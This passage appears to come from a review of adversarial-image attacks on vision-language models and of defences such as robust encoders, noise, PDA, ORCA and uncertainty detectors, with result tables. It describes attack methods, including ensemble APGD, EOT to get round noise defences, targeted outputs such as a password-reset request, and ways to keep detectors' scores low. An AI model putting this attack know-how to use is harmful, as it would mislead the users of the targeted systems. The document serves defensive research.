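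A smaller model can do the optimisation instead. Perturbations made on the 1-billion-parameter InternVL2 raised the 8-billion version's reported accuracy by 2.07 points, compared with 2.81 for perturbations made on the larger model itself, and added only 39 milliseconds. Both gains start from the doubtful 82.0%. From the 2-billion to the 7-billion Qwen2-VL, the gain was 0.60 points instead of 1.03. Each test used models from a single family, which often share a type of vision encoder, and the researchers didn't test transfer between families. They also didn't test whether a perturbation made for one question helps with others about the same picture, which it would need to do for a service to prepare a picture once and reuse it.

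Methods that need less computation do about as well as VAP. VCD, which needs only one extra run of the model per word, beat VAP by 0.3 points on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL and trailed it by 0.5 on InternVL2 and DeepSeek-VL2. Adding VAP to VCD raised the score by another 1.1 to 1.3 points on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 but lowered it by 0.05 on Qwen2-VL. The paper doesn't compare VAP with a simpler method that uses the same amount of computation, such as asking the question about 20 slightly noisy copies of the image and taking the majority answer.

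Other methods use perturbed pictures only before the model answers questions. *VCE* (2026) compares a model's internal states for original and perturbed pictures, finds the directions associated with hallucination and edits the model's weights to suppress them. The edited model takes no longer to answer than the original. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* also computes its correction in advance and applies the same one to every picture. The paper suggests adapting the correction to each input in future work, which could bring back some of the extra computation that VAP needs for every question.

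## Defences in training and at the time of use

A defence against adversarial images has to keep answers right when someone has altered the picture to make them wrong, whereas VAP and similar methods try to improve answers about ordinary pictures. Developers can train a model to resist altered pictures or add protection when the model is in use. The strongest protection in published tests comes from replacing CLIP with a vision encoder trained on attacked pictures from the start, though a strong attack still more than halves caption scores. Most defences added at the time of use have been tested against weaker attacks. The tests also leave out attacks on attention, and few measure hallucination on attacked pictures.

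### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a model sees attacked pictures together with the right answers. Malik and colleagues write this as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L is the same loss that an untargeted attack uses. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs a few steps of PGD to find δ and then adjusts the weights using the attacked pictures. With three PGD steps, an update takes roughly four times as much computation as in ordinary training, because every step needs its own pass through the model.

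Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.3 on a clean picture and 2.5 on the worst altered version, while another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first set and adversarial training favours the second, which is why robust models tend to do somewhat worse on clean pictures.

### Staying close to CLIP

Most defences of this kind retrain only the vision encoder to save computation. TeCoA, an early example, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet photographs so that an attacked image still matches its class label. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that labels such as "a photo of a dog" carry too little meaning for captioning and question answering, so the robustness is largely limited to classification.

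FARE needs no labels. It trains a new encoder f to give an attacked picture nearly the same vectors that the original CLIP gives the clean one:

min over f of the average of [ max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f_CLIP(x)‖² ]

FARE and Sim-CLIP both keep their vectors close to CLIP's. With FARE, the language model in LLaVA receives vectors similar to those it was trained on, so a developer can replace CLIP with FARE without retraining anything else.

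Malik and colleagues argue that requiring an encoder to reproduce CLIP's vectors for clean photographs limits its robustness. Those vectors partly reflect fine patterns that a tiny change to the image can alter. The encoder has to keep responding to these patterns to reproduce the vectors, even though resisting attacks requires ignoring the patterns.

The dual method keeps FARE's term and adds a caption-based term that moves an attacked picture's vector towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. In one published example, a picture of a crane was attacked with a budget of 2/255. With FARE, LLaVA described it as a giraffe; with TeCoA, as a giraffe statue; and with the dual method, as a crane lifting concrete.

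### Caption scores under a strong attack

Malik and colleagues dropped the requirement to imitate CLIP. They trained LLaVA in its usual two stages with encoders that were already adversarially trained. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP, and the larger AdvXL-G learned from web images and captions, and AdvXL-G had extra adversarial training on ImageNet's class labels. ViT-B/16 learned from ImageNet alone.

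The table shows results on clean pictures and on pictures attacked with a budget of 8/255. Caption scores are CIDEr averages over two collections, and question scores are average accuracies over four, with 500 pictures from each collection. CIDEr measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people, giving more weight to distinctive phrases, and can exceed 100. The ensemble attack runs APGD against several correct answers for each picture, then tries again at higher numerical precision on the pictures where the first attacks failed.

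| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single APGD | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| FARE | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.33 | 20.32 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 56.25 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |
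| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.11 | 65.33 | 43.47 | 49.44 | 30.19 |

FARE's caption score under the ensemble attack is a third of its score under a single APGD run, so testing with only the weaker APGD attack makes FARE look much more robust than it is. Under the ensemble attack, FARE keeps 15% of its clean score, while AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 43%.

The results don't show that the requirement to imitate CLIP is the cause. FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L also differ in the amount of training data, since FARE's adversarial training used only ImageNet. ViT-B/16, which like AdvXLCLIP-L didn't have to imitate CLIP, did worse than FARE. A fair test would train two encoders on the same attacked web images and require only one of them to imitate CLIP.

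Malik and colleagues ruled out the possibility that FARE did badly because LLaVA's language model had not adapted to it. When they fine-tuned the whole language model around FARE, its COCO caption score under the ensemble attack was 18.0, compared with 17.9 in the main test.

Captions in the training data also seem to matter. AdvXL-G is larger than AdvXLCLIP-L but did worse, which suggests that its extra training on class labels removed details that captions need. In a quick test before training LLaVA, the researchers fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then attacked the result as a classifier. Encoders trained on attacked images with captions did much better than those trained only on ImageNet.

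AdvXLCLIP-L kept its advantage over FARE when attackers tried to make the model produce a particular sentence. Malik and colleagues tested 25 images with three target outputs, including a web link and a request to reset a password, and ran APGD for 10,000 steps. The attack succeeded almost every time against ordinary CLIP. FARE gave partial protection at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and little at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed most attacks at both budgets.

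Adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP did little harm to a model using the FARE encoder. At 8/255, they cut the ordinary CLIP model's COCO score to 2.0, but the FARE model still scored 114.1, compared with 117.3 on clean images. All these models used the same language model, which supports the earlier evidence from the sink attack that transfer depends mainly on the encoder. Images made on FARE, however, cut the ordinary CLIP model's score to 44.9.

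Robust encoders are more sensitive than CLIP to some ordinary changes in an image. Caption scores on COCO fell by 14% with CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE between the mildest fog and the thickest. Reduced contrast lowered scores further, by 31% with CLIP and 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L. CLIP might therefore work better for a camera in bad weather, even though it is easier to attack.

### Training the language model on attacked pictures

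The last row of the table shows the effect of adding adversarial training to LLaVA's second stage, instruction tuning, while keeping the encoder fixed. This raised the caption score under the ensemble attack by only 1.9 points, compared with the 28.5-point difference between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L. Accuracy on questions rose more, by 4.3 points.

The same training failed with ordinary CLIP. The caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The model still had almost no protection against the ensemble attack. Malik and colleagues report an average caption score of zero, although the separate scores of 1.26 and 0.38 average 0.8. Even under a single APGD run at 4/255, it scored 3.3, below the 9.6 of the version without adversarial training. They cite a concurrent study that also found such training fails with a non-robust CLIP encoder.

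A likely reason is that the fixed encoder distorted the attacked pictures before the language model received them. The model had to learn correct answers from misleading visual tokens, and may have learned to rely less on the picture. That would explain the lower score on clean pictures, but nobody has tested it, for example by asking the model the same questions without a picture.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, also training the encoder during the second stage lowered the caption score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The short extra training seems to have damaged robustness that the encoder had gained from far more data.

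### Robust encoders and hallucination

Low caption scores under attack show that the captions match human descriptions less closely, but not whether the model invents objects or leaves them out. In one example at 8/255, LLaVA with FARE described a cat as a black bear walking on a log. With Sim-CLIP it reported a fish in a tank, and with AdvXLCLIP-L it still described a cat.

Malik and colleagues also ran POPE, apparently on clean pictures, since they describe no attack in this test. The results therefore show a side effect of robust training, not protection from induced hallucination. Ordinary CLIP had the highest average F1 of the single encoders, at 86.35. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 83.42, or 84.80 with adversarial instruction tuning, while FARE scored 77.06 and Sim-CLIP 74.33.

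The researchers conclude that their encoders control hallucination better than FARE does. Accuracy and F1 together allow a closer look at four of the encoders. The table gives the share of present objects that LLaVA recognised and the share of absent ones that it reported, in percent. (For the random list, it assumes 2,910 questions, 1,410 of them about absent objects, because only then do the figures for present objects agree across the lists.)

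| Vision encoder | Present objects recognised | Random absent objects reported | Popular | Co-occurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| FARE | 66 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| AdvXL-H | 77 | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| AdvXL-G | 78 | 6 | 11 | 18 |

FARE's low F1 comes from missed objects. With FARE, LLaVA reported absent objects about as rarely as with CLIP, whereas AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G doubled the rate for popular and co-occurring objects. If hallucination means inventing objects, FARE is better than the AdvXL encoders despite its lower F1.

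The table is also relevant to dataset bias. False "yes" answers were about 4 points higher with AdvXL-G than with CLIP for random objects, and 9 points higher for co-occurring ones. The relative increase was larger for random objects, so these figures don't show whether robust encoders increase reliance on context. The published tables give only F1 for AdvXLCLIP-L. With adversarial instruction tuning, its F1 was 5.7 points lower on the co-occurring list than on the random one, compared with 2.8 points for CLIP. Since the present objects are the same on both lists, most of that difference must come from false "yes" answers.

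POPE scores on clean images have little to do with robustness, as a test with two encoders shows. Combining AdvXL-H with ordinary CLIP gave an average POPE F1 of 86.68, slightly above CLIP alone. But a single APGD run at 8/255 cut the pair's COCO caption score to 10.8, compared with 72.7 for AdvXL-H alone. The pair is easier to attack because misleading the weaker encoder is enough.

### Adding noise to the picture

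Malik and colleagues also tried to protect a LLaVA model that uses ordinary CLIP by adding random noise to each input picture. This raised scores under the ensemble attack from near zero to about the level of robust models and hardly changed scores on clean pictures.

Random noise works as a defence because it disrupts the adversarial pattern, which depends on many small pixel changes acting together. The researchers describe clean pictures as lying in a broad region that CLIP learned during training, where a little noise makes little difference, and attacked pictures as being pushed into a fragile region outside it. Adding noise moved the vectors of attacked pictures much further than those of clean ones, mostly towards the vectors of the clean originals. The cosine similarity between the attacked and original pictures' vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction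 tuning, the similarity was already about 0.95 before noise was added, which left little to correct.

An attacker who expects noise can plan for it with expectation over transformations (EOT). Instead of attacking one picture, EOT looks for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy copies:

max over δ of the average over n of L(x + δ + n, p, y)

where n is random noise. Noise still helped against an ensemble attack with EOT. Malik and colleagues nevertheless warn that the benefit does not extend to a fully adaptive attacker with access to the model's weights, and they recommend noise only when the attacker doesn't know what happens to the picture before the model reads it. They give no score for such an attacker, so the size of the remaining protection is unknown.

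Changing the prompt helped much less. The researchers warned the model that the image might be, or definitely was, adversarially perturbed, and also tried putting a random string or sentence before the request. An earlier study had reported improvements from such prompts under a single APGD run, but under the ensemble attack the gains for ordinary CLIP were marginal.

Noise can also make a model miss real objects, as the earlier POPE tests showed, and caption scores and question accuracy may not reflect these misses. A service that adds noise should therefore check for both missed and invented objects at the noise strength it uses.

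### Rephrasing the question

An attacker who optimises a picture for one question can't be sure that it works for another. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, use this to defend models they can reach only through their answers. PDA stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, and its full version has three stages:

1. Paraphrase: a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrites the user's question in five ways without seeing the picture.
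2. Decompose: the same model breaks each version into three simple questions about visible facts, such as an object's colour or position, and the vision-language model answers all 15.
3. Aggregate: GPT-4.1 mini turns each set of three answers into one, and the five results go to a majority vote.

In one example, the model was shown an attacked picture and asked whether jeans or a T-shirt was more prominent, and it chose "jeans". After questions about the garment's type and its position in the picture, the answer chosen by vote was "T-shirt".

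The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 under PGD with a budget of 2/255. The VQA-v2 column gives percentage accuracy on questions about photographs, and the ImageNet-D column gives percentage accuracy in recognising objects in generated pictures. The last column gives CLIPScore for captions, multiplied by 100.

| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked | Captions, attacked |
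|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 | 75.3 |
| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 78.3 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 | 80.6 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 77.4 |

PDA did best on questions and preserved accuracy on clean images, but FARE did better on captions. Rewording a caption request is less likely to make a decisive difference, because every version is still a request to describe the picture.

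Voting alone can't explain the gain. If each of five versions had a 45% chance of a correct answer, and all wrong answers agreed, a majority would be right only about 41% of the time. The new questions must have produced better answers before the vote, presumably because the attack was optimised for the original question and, as the tests of *Attention Hijacking* showed, ordinary PGD often fails on reworded questions.

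PDA helps less against attacks that are less tied to one question. AttackVLM alters a picture so that its features match those of another picture. On these adversarial pictures, the undefended model scored 75% on VQA-v2 and 56% on ImageNet-D, and PDA raised the scores to 79% and 61%. If this was the same LLaVA model, PDA added 5 points on attacked ImageNet-D pictures but 13 on clean ones, so it made the model better at the task without reducing the damage from the attack.

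Xu and colleagues also used EOT to attack several paraphrases, several decompositions or both at once. PDA's accuracy on VQA-v2 was 72%, 70% and 74% respectively, compared with 75% under plain PGD. The joint attack was probably not optimised well, because an attack covering both sources of variation should be at least as strong as one covering a single source. The plain attack was not very strong either. At 8/255, undefended LLaVA-1.5 still answered 39% of questions correctly, whereas the ensemble attack of Malik and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero on their VQA-v2 questions.

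Simpler methods achieve much of the gain. Compressing the picture as a JPEG raised VQA-v2 accuracy under PGD from 45% to 68%, and randomly changing the picture raised it to 70%. Combining those random changes with PDA raised it to 80%. An attacker can plan for these simpler methods, but they take almost no time. Full PDA increased the time per ImageNet-D picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. A reduced version of PDA that only rephrases and votes took 5.5 seconds. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 58.4% on VQA-v2 and from 26.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D.

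PDA also raised the scores of commercial models given adversarial images optimised on LLaVA. GPT-5's score on VQA-v2, for example, rose from 81% to 90%. The study reports no scores for these models on clean images, so the improvement may have little to do with the attack. The study also did not test hallucination or bias.

### Asking other vision models

Like Hydra, ORCA adds other models that may make different mistakes. A language model with no access to the image collects text from the vision-language model and three smaller ones: an object detector, a captioning model and a general question-answering model. If their outputs conflict, the language model sends follow-up questions for up to three rounds. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the detector found no person, while the caption did not make clear whether a person had thrown a frisbee. ORCA then prompted the vision-language model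 to describe the person and used the answer to send all the models a question about what was wearing a brown shirt.

The table shows average accuracy over POPE's three lists, in percent.

| Model | Clean, with ORCA | Adversarial Illusions, alone | Adversarial Illusions, with ORCA | AttackVLM, alone | AttackVLM, with ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 92.3 | 50.4 | 85.0 | 50.3 | 87.0 |
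| MiniGPT-4 | 93.0 | 62.3 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 83.7 |

ORCA helped the two weak models a great deal, but under either attack it raised Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy by less than a point, compared with almost 6 points on clean pictures. The attacks therefore removed nearly all of its benefit for that model. Most of the errors that the attacks added were missed objects. When the absent objects were chosen at random, MiniGPT-4 with ORCA recognised 89% of the present objects in clean pictures and 74% under Adversarial Illusions, while its false "yes" rate rose only from 2% to 4%.

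On 50 attacked pictures, ORCA lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 74% to 38% for MiniGPT-4 and from 34% to 24% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Applying JPEG compression before ORCA lowered these shares further, to 24% and 16%, although compression alone barely helped either model. Yu and colleagues did not report the benchmark's measure of how many real objects the captions include, so part of the improvement may come from captions mentioning fewer objects overall.

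ORCA is about 33 times slower on POPE than a model on its own. The two attacks targeted features that many vision models share, not ORCA itself. An attacker who knew ORCA's components could optimise one image against all of them. If the components agree on the same false object, ORCA has no conflict to investigate. Yu and colleagues list confident agreement on a wrong answer as a limitation.

A model can also check a caption against its own view of smaller parts of the picture. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* starts from an attacked photograph in which a model could not identify the objects but recognised a dog when asked about the left side. The method first asks the model to list the objects at the top, bottom, left and right. As the model writes its answer, it produces several versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest score:

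α · similarity to the list + β · similarity to the picture, measured by CLIP

If α and β are both 1, a sentence with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 1.0, higher than the 0.9 for one with 0.5 and 0.4. The first term favours objects that the model detected in some part of the picture. But the list of objects comes from the same attacked picture, and CLIP supplies the second term, so an attack that misleads CLIP can corrupt both terms.

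### Detecting unreliable answers

A system can flag an answer as unreliable instead of correcting it. Huang and colleagues look for two signs of unreliability in the numbers that enter the model's output head. One is conflict, when there is strong evidence both for and against a word. The other is ignorance, when there is little evidence.

The method treats each number as evidence for or against each output and adds up the weights on each side. It converts a total weight e into a degree of belief, 1 − exp(−e), so a weight of 2 gives 0.86 and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.10. In a simplified version with one output, conflict is the product of the two beliefs. Weights of 2 for and 0.1 against give a conflict of 0.08, and weights of 2 on each side give 0.75. The full formula also accounts for the other outputs, and the method averages the result over all the words in the answer.

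Huang and colleagues tested this on four open models and yes/no questions about pictures altered by two attacks, ANDA and PGN. They used AUROC to measure how well each score separated wrong answers from correct ones:

| Model | Ignorance | Conflict | Best baseline on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.976 | 0.921 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.702 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.700 |
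| MoF-7B | 0.999 | 0.868 | 0.674 |
| Average | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.717 |

The baseline is the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities, adjusted for answer length. The new scores were nearly perfect for one model and no better than the baseline for another, so users would have to test the method on their own model first. On ordinary hallucinations, conflict averaged 0.761 and ignorance 0.657. A detector that relies on ignorance could therefore work well on adversarial images but poorly on ordinary hallucinations.

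Computing the conflict score takes 0.9 milliseconds and the ignorance score 4.5, compared with 96 for generating the answer. Methods that sample ten answers and compare them take about 900 milliseconds. However, the new scores require access to the model's internal numbers, which users of most commercial models don't have. The scores can be used to flag an answer but not to correct it.

The attacks did not try to avoid detection, but an attacker with access to the weights could add a term that keeps conflict and ignorance low. Detectors that use word probabilities face a more basic problem with targeted attacks such as VMA, which directly maximise the probability of a false answer and so make the model look confident.

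### Attacks on attention, and tests for bias

The published tests of these defences use attacks on answers or on image features. Only methods for reducing hallucination, such as OPERA, have been tested against the sink attack, with mixed results. How well the other defences would work against attacks on attention can therefore only be inferred.

Robust encoders are the most promising defence, because an adversarial image reaches the language model's attention only through the encoder's output. If that output barely changes, the attention weights should barely change either. PDA looks less suitable against *Attention Hijacking*, whose adversarial images usually still work when the question changes. Adding noise might disrupt the pixel pattern in any of these attacks, but an attacker could include noisy copies of the image when optimising it.

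The table compares what each defence needs and which tests it has faced.

| Defence | Access to the model | Extra time per answer | Attack that took the defence into account | Hallucination test on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder | Weights, with retraining for AdvXLCLIP-L | None with an encoder of the same size | Yes | No |
| Noise | None | Almost none | EOT, but no fully adaptive attack | No |
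| PDA | None | 1 to 11 seconds | EOT | No |
| ORCA | None | About 33 times as long | No | POPE and captions |
| Local perception search | Control over sentence choice | Several versions of each sentence | No | Yes |
| Conflict and ignorance | Internal states | 1 to 5 milliseconds | No | Wrong answers in general |

None of the defence studies was designed to measure dataset bias under attack, and none tested for social stereotypes. ORCA's POPE scores allow a rough check for dataset bias using the bias gap, the difference in accuracy between random and co-occurring objects. With ORCA applied, the gap grew by 0.3 to 2.7 points in all three models under Adversarial Illusions, but in none of them under AttackVLM. One point represents only three questions, so the figures don't show that the attacks amplified bias in the defended models, or that ORCA prevented it.
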